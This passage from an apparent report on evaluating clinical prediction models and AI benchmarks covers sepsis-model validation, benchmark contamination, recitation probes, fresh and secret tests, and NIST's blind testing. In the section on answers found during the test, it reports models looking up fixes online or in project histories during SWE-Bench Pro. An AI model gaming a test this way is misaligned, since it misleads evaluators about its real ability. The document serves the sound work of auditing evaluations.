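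Counting the excluded patients as misses lowers the model's estimated sensitivity. At Michigan, the model flagged 60% of the remaining 69.9% of cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory, 51% at Oregon and 48% at MetroHealth. This method is harsh, since software can hardly give advance warning about patients who arrive already ill. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the model will help needs the figure for all cases.

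The alerts were also live during the study, which could have made the model's predictions more likely to count as correct. The definition of sepsis required that a doctor order a culture and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order both. The effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch to version 2, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. Tuttle's hospitals avoided the problem by running the model silently, with staff unable to see the scores.

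Version 2 also depends less than version 1 on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test common in suspected sepsis), the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from nine hospitals in Massachusetts. Counting only scores from before the first antibiotic or culture order made no difference under the definition used to train the model, but counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

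### Changing the label or the unit of analysis

Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on their own hospitals' earlier records, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters, mainly to learn how much the definition of sepsis matters. They labelled the encounters under three standard definitions. Sepsis-3, which researchers favour and Epic used to develop the model, produced 5,832 cases, a Medicare quality definition 2,366 and a CDC surveillance definition 3,881. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the Medicare definition and 0.85 under the CDC one. But it scored highest under Sepsis-3 on a measure that averages positive predictive value over different levels of sensitivity, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as cases. A developer free to choose both the definition and the measure could therefore pick the pair that gave the best result.

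The same study shows how much the mix of patients matters. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.92 for those visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, so including many minor cases raises the AUROC. This may partly explain why the model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less.

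Tuttle and colleagues kept the patients and the definition fixed and changed the unit of analysis. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, so a week in hospital produces more than 600. Evaluators usually reduce these to one score per stay. Tuttle's team took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave the AUROC of 0.86, with 14.5% of alerts correct.

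The researchers then judged the model's predictions as ward staff would receive them. At each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC, averaged over the hours, was 0.62. Only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six under the usual method. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

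The usual method gives a higher figure for two main reasons. First, an analyst can pick out the eight hours before sepsis only by knowing when it began, and the count leaves out any false alarm earlier in that patient's stay. Second, patients without sepsis tended to leave quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.

Other teams found smaller drops. Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions and got 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues did the same and got 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Both teams used tuned models. Tuttle's team also compared patients at the same hour of their stays. Pooling all hours improves the result for a model that gives higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins. The fall to 0.62 is therefore one of several estimates, but every team got a lower figure when it scored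 individual predictions than when it scored patients.

### Reviews of many models

Famous cases like the Epic model tend to be extreme. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015) followed up 127 newly published models and found that only 32 (25%) had been externally validated. The median change in AUROC on external validation was −0.05. AUROC fell by at least 0.03 for 19 models and did not rise by that much for any. A 2019 review of gastric cancer models, *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, found a smaller median drop of 0.029, and 81 of its 101 models had no external validation.

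The largest review covers models for heart disease and stroke. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, found 2,030 external validations of 1,382 models, though 58% of the models had none. They measured each change as a percentage of the model's original advantage over chance:

change = (external AUROC − original AUROC) / (original AUROC − 0.5) × 100

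For example, a fall from 0.77 to 0.74 is a loss of 0.03 out of 0.27, or 11%. The median change was −11.1%. In a quarter of the validations, the model lost more than 32%, and in another quarter it gained at least 2.7%. On this scale, version 1 of the Epic model lost between 50% and 61% at Michigan, far more than usual.

The drop was larger when the new patients differed more from the old ones. Clinicians rated how closely each pair of populations matched, considering the type of clinic, the entry criteria, the treatments, the period and the length of follow-up. The median drop was 3.7% for closely related populations, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones. Wessler and colleagues had no individual patient records, so they couldn't tell how much of the drop came from flaws in the models and how much from patients who were harder to rank.

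Newer models often still lack external tests. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (Lei, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 84 studies of models that predict which sepsis patients will die. Only 18 included an external validation, and four of those split their data by site or date instead of using a completely independent dataset. The average external AUROC was 0.79, which may be somewhat too high because the reviewers used the best result when a study tested several models and did not name a main one.

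### New patients and new investigators

The reviews offer some evidence about whether new patients or new investigators matter more, because developers sometimes validate their own models on new patients.

In the 2015 review, the median AUROC fell by 0.04 when at least one author of the original paper took part in the validation and by 0.05 when none did. This suggests that most of the drop occurs when a model is tested on new patients, even by its own developers, and that new investigators add only about 0.01. The estimate is rough because entirely separate authors had tested only 22 of the models, and they may have chosen different models and different kinds of patients than the original authors did.

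Wessler and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect. Validations published in the same article as the model did 9.8 percentage points better on the scale of advantage over chance than validations by unconnected authors (95% interval 5.4 to 14.2). For a typical model with an original AUROC of 0.77, that is a difference of about 0.026. Validations that the original authors published later did 7.3 points better, or about 0.020, but the interval included zero (−1.2 to 15.8). By comparison, the median losses in closely and distantly related populations differed by 13.5 points, or about 0.036.

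The 9.8 points may not all be due to the investigators. Authors who validate a model in the article that introduces it often have data from the same source, and the reviewers' three grades of similarity are too broad to adjust for that fully. If the validation is disappointing, these authors can also revise the model or leave the result out before they publish, while outsiders who publish later cannot change the original article. Isolating the effect of the investigators would require two teams to analyse the same records without seeing each other's work.

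The sepsis studies come close to such an experiment, because each of them analysed one set of patients in several defensible ways:

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran | Which scores counted | Version 1, hospital, patients | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| Tuttle | Patients or predictions as the unit | Version 2, hospitals, patients | 0.62 to 0.86 |
| Dutta | Definition of sepsis | Version 2, hospitals, patients | 0.85 to 0.94 |
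| Wong | Health system and its tuning | Version 2, definition, method | 0.82 to 0.92 |

Different analysis choices changed the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.40 on the same patients, while author overlap in the reviews had an average effect of at most about 0.03. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the sepsis researchers deliberately looked for choices that matter, while the reviews average over many cases in which little changed. It still suggests why changing the investigators sometimes matters a lot. New investigators who adopt the developer's labels, exclusions and counting rules will probably get a similar result on similar patients, but if they make those choices themselves, they may get a very different one, as the Michigan team did in 2021.

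### Questions about sites, dates, labels and exclusions

An evaluator should first ask for a list of every site that supplied data for building, tuning or testing the model. Results from a site that supplied both tuning and test data can still be useful, but they apply to sites that will also tune the model. Testing at one new site is rarely enough. Researchers have externally validated the logistic EuroSCORE, a well-known model of risk in heart surgery, 94 times, and Wessler and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.90. Someone who saw only one of those results could have thought the model useless or excellent, depending on which one they saw. The evaluator should therefore ask for separate results from each site and give most weight to the site most like the one where the model will be used.

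A new site isn't always necessary, however. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* argues that if the original dataset was large and represented the intended patients, and the developer tested the model properly within it, an immediate external validation may add little. The paper prefers this internal testing to a token validation on a small or convenient sample. Public datasets are a common source of convenient samples. Of the 84 studies that Lei and colleagues reviewed, 36 built their models mainly on versions of one public intensive-care database, and eight of the 18 external validations relied on public databases of the same kind, which the researchers may have known well even if the data were new to their model.

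The dates of the training, tuning and test records should be equally specific. Version 1 of the Epic model was trained on records that were three to six years old by the time of the Michigan test, and treatment and coding habits can change in that time. Dutta's team trained on encounters from January to May 2023 and tested on encounters from March to August 2024, so readers can see that the periods don't overlap. Readers can also use the dates to check whether the model was already sending alerts when staff made the decisions that later became labels.

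The evaluator needs to know the exact rule for labeling someone a positive case, who wrote it, and whether the developer trained the model on the same rule. If the label depends on something staff did, such as ordering a drug, the evaluator should check whether the model's inputs included that action or its outputs could have prompted it. Similarly, if the pharmacy model's input includes helpline logs in which a pharmacist has already typed "check warfarin", the model may name the right interaction just by relying on that note. Once the data are in place, recalculating the result under a second reasonable definition of a positive case takes little work. It also helps to check some labels by hand, as Dutta's team did with 35 patient records.

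Exclusions are easy to overlook because authors usually report them as a share of all cases. Tuttle and colleagues left out 119 stays in which the model's first score coincided with the onset of sepsis. Those were less than 0.4% of all stays but about 10% of the sepsis cases. An evaluator should ask how many positive cases each exclusion removed and whether the developer proposed it, then recalculate sensitivity with those cases counted as misses. If the company in the pharmacy example had dropped every question with a misspelt drug name, the hospital could count all of those questions as failures and check whether the model still met its threshold.

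## Whether the model had already seen the test

A hospital's patients are new to a prediction model if the developer never had their records. It is harder to be sure that test questions are new to a language model, because developers train these models on much of the public internet, which includes many test questions and their answers. If the model has memorized some of the answers, its score overstates how well it would do on unpublished questions.

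### Routes from the test to the model

Test questions and answers can reach a model in at least five ways:

- Copies of the questions are in the training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, traced examples to tests whose authors had taken the questions from the web, to online quizzes that reused a test's questions, and to papers and blogs that quoted them.
- Reworded or translated versions are in the training data, sometimes because another model wrote that data. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found rephrased versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, a programming test, in a training set that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had generated.
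- The solutions are public. Many programming tests use real bugs from open-source software, and anyone can read the fixes in the same repositories as the code.
- The developer tunes the model towards a known test. It may collect training data that resemble the test, or build several versions of the model and keep the one that scores best. The questions themselves need never enter the training data.
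- The model finds the answer online during the test.

The pharmacy company could truthfully report that none of its 500 questions were in the training data, but the score would still be too high if its engineers had spent months adjusting the model to do better on those questions.

### An outside runner with a public test

Hiring an outsider to run a public test does not prevent the model from having seen the test beforehand, because the outsider tests the same model with the same memory. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of real software bugs, on its own computers, and it now labels the test "Flawed".

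An outsider's result may match the developer's because both contain the same error. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says it reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 to check its own setup. A match like this is good evidence that the developer reported its run accurately, but it is no evidence about contamination, which would raise both scores by the same amount. In the control table, an outside runner changes the row for the run but not the row for the secrecy of the test.

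### Searching the training data for copies

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test's text. Xu and colleagues built an index of 46 terabytes of internet text and looked up questions from 24 tests. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word, and calculated

η = (strings that appear in the text collection) / (all strings from the question).

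They called a question "dirty" if η was at least 80%, "suspicious" if it was from 20% up to 80%, and "clean" if it was below 20%. If a question yields 40 strings and 34 of them appear in the collection, η is 85% and the question is dirty. For tests with more than 1,000 questions, they sampled 1,000.

| Test | The Pile (text to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
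| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, knowledge of 57 subjects | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| SWE-bench, software bugs | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Pile and DCLM-baseline are public collections of training text, and Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages. Across all the tests, 82.6% of the dirty questions in DCLM-baseline appeared in the test's own format next to the correct answer, 10.9% appeared without an answer, and 1% were false alarms.

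The 27.7% figure for MMLU does not show that any particular model trained on those questions. The leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can search only public collections, and a developer may have removed the copies before training. Developers can search their own data and sometimes report what they find, but then they control the check. Yang and colleagues, for example, cite OpenAI's report that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data.

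An evaluator also can't tell how much the score rose just by finding copies. Llemma's developers found a few GSM8K questions in the training data for their mathematics models, yet the models did about as well on new questions as on old ones.

A search can also miss contamination. Xu and colleagues searched only for exact, case-sensitive matches to the questions, not for solutions published elsewhere. They counted only one of 500 SWE-bench tasks as contaminated in the 2025 crawl. But OpenAI later got three leading models to recite details of SWE-bench tasks and their fixes, probably because developers also train on the repositories where the bugs came from.

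### Reworded questions

Yang and colleagues showed that a text search can miss reworded test questions. They had a language model reword every question in a test, checked that the usual search for shared strings no longer found a match, and trained small models on the reworded questions. In one GSM8K question, ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". In the new version they "produce 16 eggs each day", with the same numbers and answer.

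| Test | Model | Original score | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

These models are small, with 13 billion parameters each, but they scored as well as GPT-4, the strongest model of the time. Training on a translated test worked almost as well. Llama 2 13B scored 80.9 on the English MMLU after training on a Chinese version of it.

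Accidental contamination would rarely have so large an effect. For MMLU, the models were trained on the reworded test 16 times, while a developer who unknowingly collects a few paraphrases in a huge amount of web text may train on each one once. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a dishonest developer could hide, or a careless one could miss, than of how much typical scores are inflated.

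The paper offers a stronger search. For each test question, software finds the training items closest in meaning, and a capable language model then checks whether any of them is the same question reworded. This search found that between 8% and 18% of HumanEval overlapped with widely used public training sets. It still requires the training data, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model without the developer's cooperation.

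### Asking the model what it remembers

Someone with access only to the model can test whether it remembers a benchmark. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models the description of a bug and asked which file needed fixing, without showing them the code. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, and did substantially worse on comparable bugs from outside it. The comparison matters because a model might guess some file names from knowing how a popular project organises its code.

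OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a more persistent approach. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full details of each task, including the fix, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns, changing tactics as it went. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. All three models recalled some tasks:

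- OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one bug from a short snippet of its description.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in another and quoted a programmer's comment in the code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to recite details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

Reciting test material is strong evidence that a model has seen it. Failing to recite it is weak evidence that the model hasn't because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a model trained on reworded questions won't complete the original wording. Recitation also doesn't measure how much seeing the material affected the score, since a model may remember a fix for a bug that it could have fixed anyway.

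### Editing the old questions

If a test is contaminated, its owners can write a new one, but this is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 448 questions in GPQA cost over $120,000, or about $270 each. Many researchers have therefore tried editing old tests automatically instead, for example by replacing words with synonyms, shuffling the answer options or translating the questions.

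Sun and colleagues tested 20 such methods on ten models and five tests. They chose models that passed three different checks for contamination, then contaminated them on purpose, either mildly (one pass through the test mixed with 20,000 other items) or intensively (three passes through the test alone). They used two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the edited version. Low fidelity means that the edit changed what the question measures.
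- Resistance is the share of edited questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals. Low resistance means that memory of the originals still affects the score.

They compared results question by question because total scores can match by coincidence. A model might get the first two of five questions right on the original test and the last two right on the edited one, and score 40% both times.

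Some of the results for MMLU, under mild contamination, were:

| Edit | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 |
| Six edits combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions that test recall of the same material | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Light edits to the test questions barely reduced the effect of a model having already seen them, and heavier edits helped more but often changed the question. For example, an automatic edit added "in the United States" to a question about the voting age, which made the original answer wrong. Of the 16 methods that aim to keep a question's meaning, none was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unedited questions on every one of the five tests.

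The results are better for some material. On RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and events, translation into Chinese scored above 0.96 on both measures, while the unedited test had a resistance of 0.71. The resistance measure may also be too strict, because training on a thousand mathematics problems could make a model slightly better at mathematics, which counts against the edit. An evaluator who receives an "updated" version of a public test should still ask for evidence that the update worked, since a lower score may only mean that the edited questions are harder.

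### Fresh tests: GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used only new questions. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write a new version of GSM8K without using language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing its answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the annotator's answer differed from the original. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. The researchers then dropped 170 to match the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205.

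Three checks suggested that the new test was no harder than GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Others averaged 4.4 new problems solved in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both tests.

The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points, too large to be due to chance with this many questions. Scores fell for almost every Phi and Mistral model, regardless of size, and fell less in a few other families. Scores for the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, barely changed. Two models with equal scores on GSM8K could therefore be several points apart on GSM1k, enough to change leaderboard rankings.

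Memorization probably explains only some of the drops. Models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave the GSM8K questions. Models that gave them higher probability tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. One of the models with the largest drops gave the questions fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on the steps of its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this feedback conveyed how to solve GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves, which a text search would not have detected.

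The drops also don't mean that these models couldn't reason. Phi-2, a small model, fell by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Contamination may still inflate the scores of leading models. Mistral Large, the most capable model in its family, was the only one whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. More probably, a model that can already solve school mathematics gains nothing from having seen the answers, though it could gain a lot on a test it still does poorly on.

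### Why ImageNet-v2 looked different

The idea for GSM1k came from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new versions of two tests, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, that researchers had used for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The paper divides such a drop into three parts:

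old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is how much years of tuning to the old test raised the score on it. The distribution gap is the effect of any difference in difficulty between the two tests. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, sampling error was about one point, too small to explain the drop.

Separating the other two parts of the drop requires comparing a long series of models. Later developers had more chances to tune their models to the old test, so if tuning explained the drop, later models should have dropped further. They dropped less. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the old test to 95.5% on the new one, while an early neural network's fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. On ImageNet, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The rankings also barely changed. The top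 ImageNet model moved to third place, and AlexNet, an early model, stayed in 64th.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-v2 to how the pictures had been matched. ImageNet-v2 therefore provides little evidence that a decade of tuning to a public test had misled anyone about which model was best.

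The two studies suggest that if every model's score drops by a similar amount on a fresh test and their ranking holds, the new questions are probably harder. If some model families drop and others with similar scores on the original test don't, contamination or tuning is more likely. An evaluator should therefore run a fresh test on several models from different developers, even when only one matters for the decision.

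### Questions newer than the model

A time split is an easier way to get a fresh test. The evaluator uses only questions written after the model's training data ended. LiveCodeBench makes this possible by collecting dated problems from programming contests. Xu and colleagues found none of LiveCodeBench's 880 problems in the text they searched.

Test questions don't stay new for long. The 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, could not have been in text collected before 2024, but by January 2025 three of them had turned up in a single web crawl. A model trained on that crawl should be tested on newer problems.

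Time splits have other weaknesses. The evaluator usually has to take the cutoff date from the developer, and later rounds of training may include newer material than the first. A contest may get harder from one year to the next, and the resulting fall in scores can look like contamination. Including a model with a later cutoff helps distinguish the two, because contamination should not make its scores fall at the same date. A new question may also repeat an old idea, such as a standard trick from earlier contests.

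A further problem with tests of web search is that the model may already know what it is supposed to look up. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is about whether search agents search for answers or only verify what they already know. Recent questions help in such tests because the model can't have learned the answers in training, but the answers still have to be online for it to find.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

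Developers used SWE-bench Verified more than almost any other programming test in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers review tasks from the original SWE-bench and keep 500 good ones. Each task is a bug report from one of 12 open-source projects. The model changes the code and passes if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training.

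Faulty tasks increased the effect of contamination on scores. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve reliably, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In some, the hidden tests required a detail that the bug report never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. A model could pass if it remembered the original fix, but otherwise it would have to guess the name.

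GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter added to the Django web framework "around 4.1 or 4.2", a detail that appears in Django's release notes but not in the task. If memory accounts for all 31 solutions, it added about 6 percentage points to the model's score on the 500-task test. This estimate is rough, because the model may have guessed a few correctly, and memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

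The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, and the other tasks are sound, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best models were already close to that, so further gains would mostly have come from remembering or guessing.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer test with longer tasks, some from private code. It had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there in its own probing, and no model recited a complete fix. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation within the year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

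OpenAI found these problems in a test that it had helped to make, and its audit covered its own model and those of two rivals. This is evidence that a developer will sometimes report contamination against its own interest. OpenAI published examples of recalled tasks but no count of how many each model could recall, so an outsider should still ask for that count.

### Answers found during the test

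Models taking SWE-Bench Pro could also look up answers during the test, which cleaning the training data could not prevent. They work as agents with tools and sometimes an internet connection, and the bugs have public fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor built an agent to read records of what models did during the test, and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up 63% of its successful fixes in the project's history or online.

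Cursor then blocked both sources and ran the test again. According to the website gmagazine, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 87.1% score comes from the same run as the count of copied answers, the model looked up fixes for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points when it couldn't, so it could probably have solved around three-quarters of those tasks by itself. Counting copied answers would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect on the score, and a second run with the sources blocked gives a better estimate.

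The same report adds that newer models looked up answers more often than older ones, and the largest gap, 20.7 points, was for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding models copying solutions from project histories. In this case, outsiders running a public test did catch the contamination, because it happened during their own runs and left a record.

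*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts such leaks by severity, for agents that answer questions by searching the web:

- In benchmark metadata leakage, the search results include addresses that contain the test's name or a question's number. The agent may not have opened the page yet, but its search has already drifted from the subject to the test.
- In question-context leakage, the agent finds material about the question that narrows down the possible answers.
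- In explicit answer leakage, it finds a page with both the question and the correct answer.

Evaluators can easily check whether a model looked up the test online while taking it. They can search the model's logs for the name of the test and for long strings from its questions, then read the flagged cases. Blocking known addresses also helps, though new copies can appear at any time. Cutting off the internet is safer, but it changes what the test measures if real users would let the model search. Evaluators can run the test with and without internet access and report both scores.

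### Who holds a secret test

The remaining option is to keep the questions secret from developers, which closes all the earlier routes. The main threat to that secrecy is running the test. Most leading models run on their developers' own computers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer may then have a copy of every question. It doesn't have the reference answers, but its staff or a stronger model could work out many of them.

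Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to several companies in this way. They believed that companies don't usually train on such queries, but they still held back a small number of finished problems that they never sent to anyone. If a later model did much better on the exposed problems than on the reserve, that would suggest a leak. However, a small reserve can reveal only a large leak. With a reserve the size of FrontierMath's 50-question holdout, the gap would have to exceed ten points to be reliable evidence.

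An evaluator with a secret test can reduce the risk through a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions or train on them, and requires it to delete its logs and name the staff who have access. But the evaluator can rarely verify any of this. Running the model on a computer that the developer can't read is safer. This is simple for models that anyone can download but requires the developer's consent for others. An evaluator can also query the model through an ordinary customer account, so that nothing marks the questions as a test. The questions remain in the developer's logs, but its staff have no particular reason to look for them.

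OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings for tests that are published. A canary string is a unique series of characters that the test's owner puts in every file so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. It doesn't help if developers don't look for it, or if someone quotes a question on a blog without including the string.

The hospital in the pharmacy example faces the same choice. If it sends its ward questions to the company's servers, the model won't have seen them before the first test, but later versions may have. It could send half of them this year and keep the rest for the next version of the model. It should also keep the pharmacists' reference answers on its own computers and do the marking there.

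### NIST's blind tests

A government body can hold the questions instead. NIST (2026) published the plan for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July 2026. AITE tests models on "blind" data, which their developers have not seen, inside what NIST calls a sequestered environment. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others. NIST hosts the test, calculates the scores and publishes them with measures of uncertainty.

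This arrangement divides control more evenly than most. An outsider supplies the data, a second outsider runs the test and computes the score, and the developer supplies only the model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests to begin with:

| Task | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| Reading images used to control quantum dots, tiny electronic devices | 641 |
| Checking images of variants in human DNA | 10,000 |
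| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 |

Evaluations were due to begin in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The programme started with results from a single example model. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests but has given no dates for later phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

NIST says in its *FAQs* that it will protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. Any model that works with NIST's interface can take part. An evaluator who relies on a result needs to know where the model ran, because the test questions would leave NIST's control if it ran on the developer's own servers. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on other data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer with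 a weak model can stay away.

### The case against secret tests

The main objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't check them. OpenAI and its engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tasks, and anyone else could have done the same. Faults are common even in careful work. Three engineers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, and about a third of the problems written for GSM1k didn't pass the check in which a second person solved them. If a secret test has similar faults, its users may never find out, and a developer who thinks its score is wrong can't show it.

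The holder of a secret test may also have a conflict of interest. Scale AI, which created GSM1k and SWE-Bench Pro, sells training data to AI developers. Such a company could sell a client material that resembles its own secret test, even unintentionally, if the same people write the test questions and the training examples. A model trained on their examples picks up their habits, and may then do better when they write or mark a test. Rivals who bought their data elsewhere would be at a disadvantage, even though the client never saw the test questions.

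The holder can partly answer the first objection by letting an independent reviewer inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement and by publishing a sample. Zhang and colleagues published 50 problems from GSM1k and promised to release their testing software. They also promised to publish the whole test by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. Releasing the full test lets outsiders check old results, but it also ends the test's useful life. To prove that nobody altered the questions in the meantime, the holder can publish a cryptographic hash of the file at the start. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes.

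The conflict of interest is harder to remove. A test holder that also sells training data can name its clients, assign different staff to each job, and keep the two sets of files apart, but readers mostly have to trust that it did. Having a body that sells no data, such as NIST, run the test removes the host's conflict but not the data provider's. If the organisation that supplied a dataset also has a model on the leaderboard, or sells data to a company that does, the test is not blind for everyone. NIST publishes the names of the organisations that submit models, so a reader who knows who supplied the data can check for overlap.

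## Who wrote the tasks and the scoring rules

A test can favour one model even if no developer has seen the questions. Whoever writes the test chooses the topics, sets the difficulty, decides which answers are correct and removes questions that seem faulty, and each of these choices can change the result even when it is reasonable.

### How an author shapes a score without cheating

Suppose the pharmacy company's model answers 90% of questions about drug interactions correctly and 60% of questions about dosage, while a rival's model gets 80% of both. If four-fifths of the test is about interactions, the company's model scores 84% and the rival's scores 80%. If the topics are split evenly, the company's model drops to 75% and the rival's stays at 80%. The company probably knows most about the topics it worked on hardest, so its staff may write more questions about them without thinking about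 the score.

Difficulty determines how large a lead looks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a question separates the leading systems as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z, from 0 to 1, is how far developers have already seen or tuned for the question. The function φ is largest when θ equals c. Very easy questions separate nobody, and neither do questions that every model fails. This is a theoretical model, but it shows what an author can do. Two models that score 97% and 96% on routine questions might score 40% and 20% on hard ones, and an announcement could use either pair.

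The rule for a correct answer matters as much as the questions do, as the competing definitions of sepsis showed for hospital models.

Authors also remove questions after seeing results. Suppose the company's model and a rival's each pass 400 of the 500 pharmacy questions. The company's staff review only the 100 that their own model failed, find 30 with faulty reference answers, and drop them. The rival's model had passed 12 of those 30, so the company's model now scores 400 out of 470 (85%) and the rival's scores 388 out of 470 (83%). Every dropped question was faulty, but the staff didn't check the questions that their own model passed.

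Filtering can also lower a model's score. Authors who want a hard test often discard every question that a particular current model can answer. That model then starts near zero, while an equally good model that wasn't used as the filter still gets credit for the questions it happens to get right. The filtering model's score is therefore not comparable with the others.

### FrontierMath and its funding

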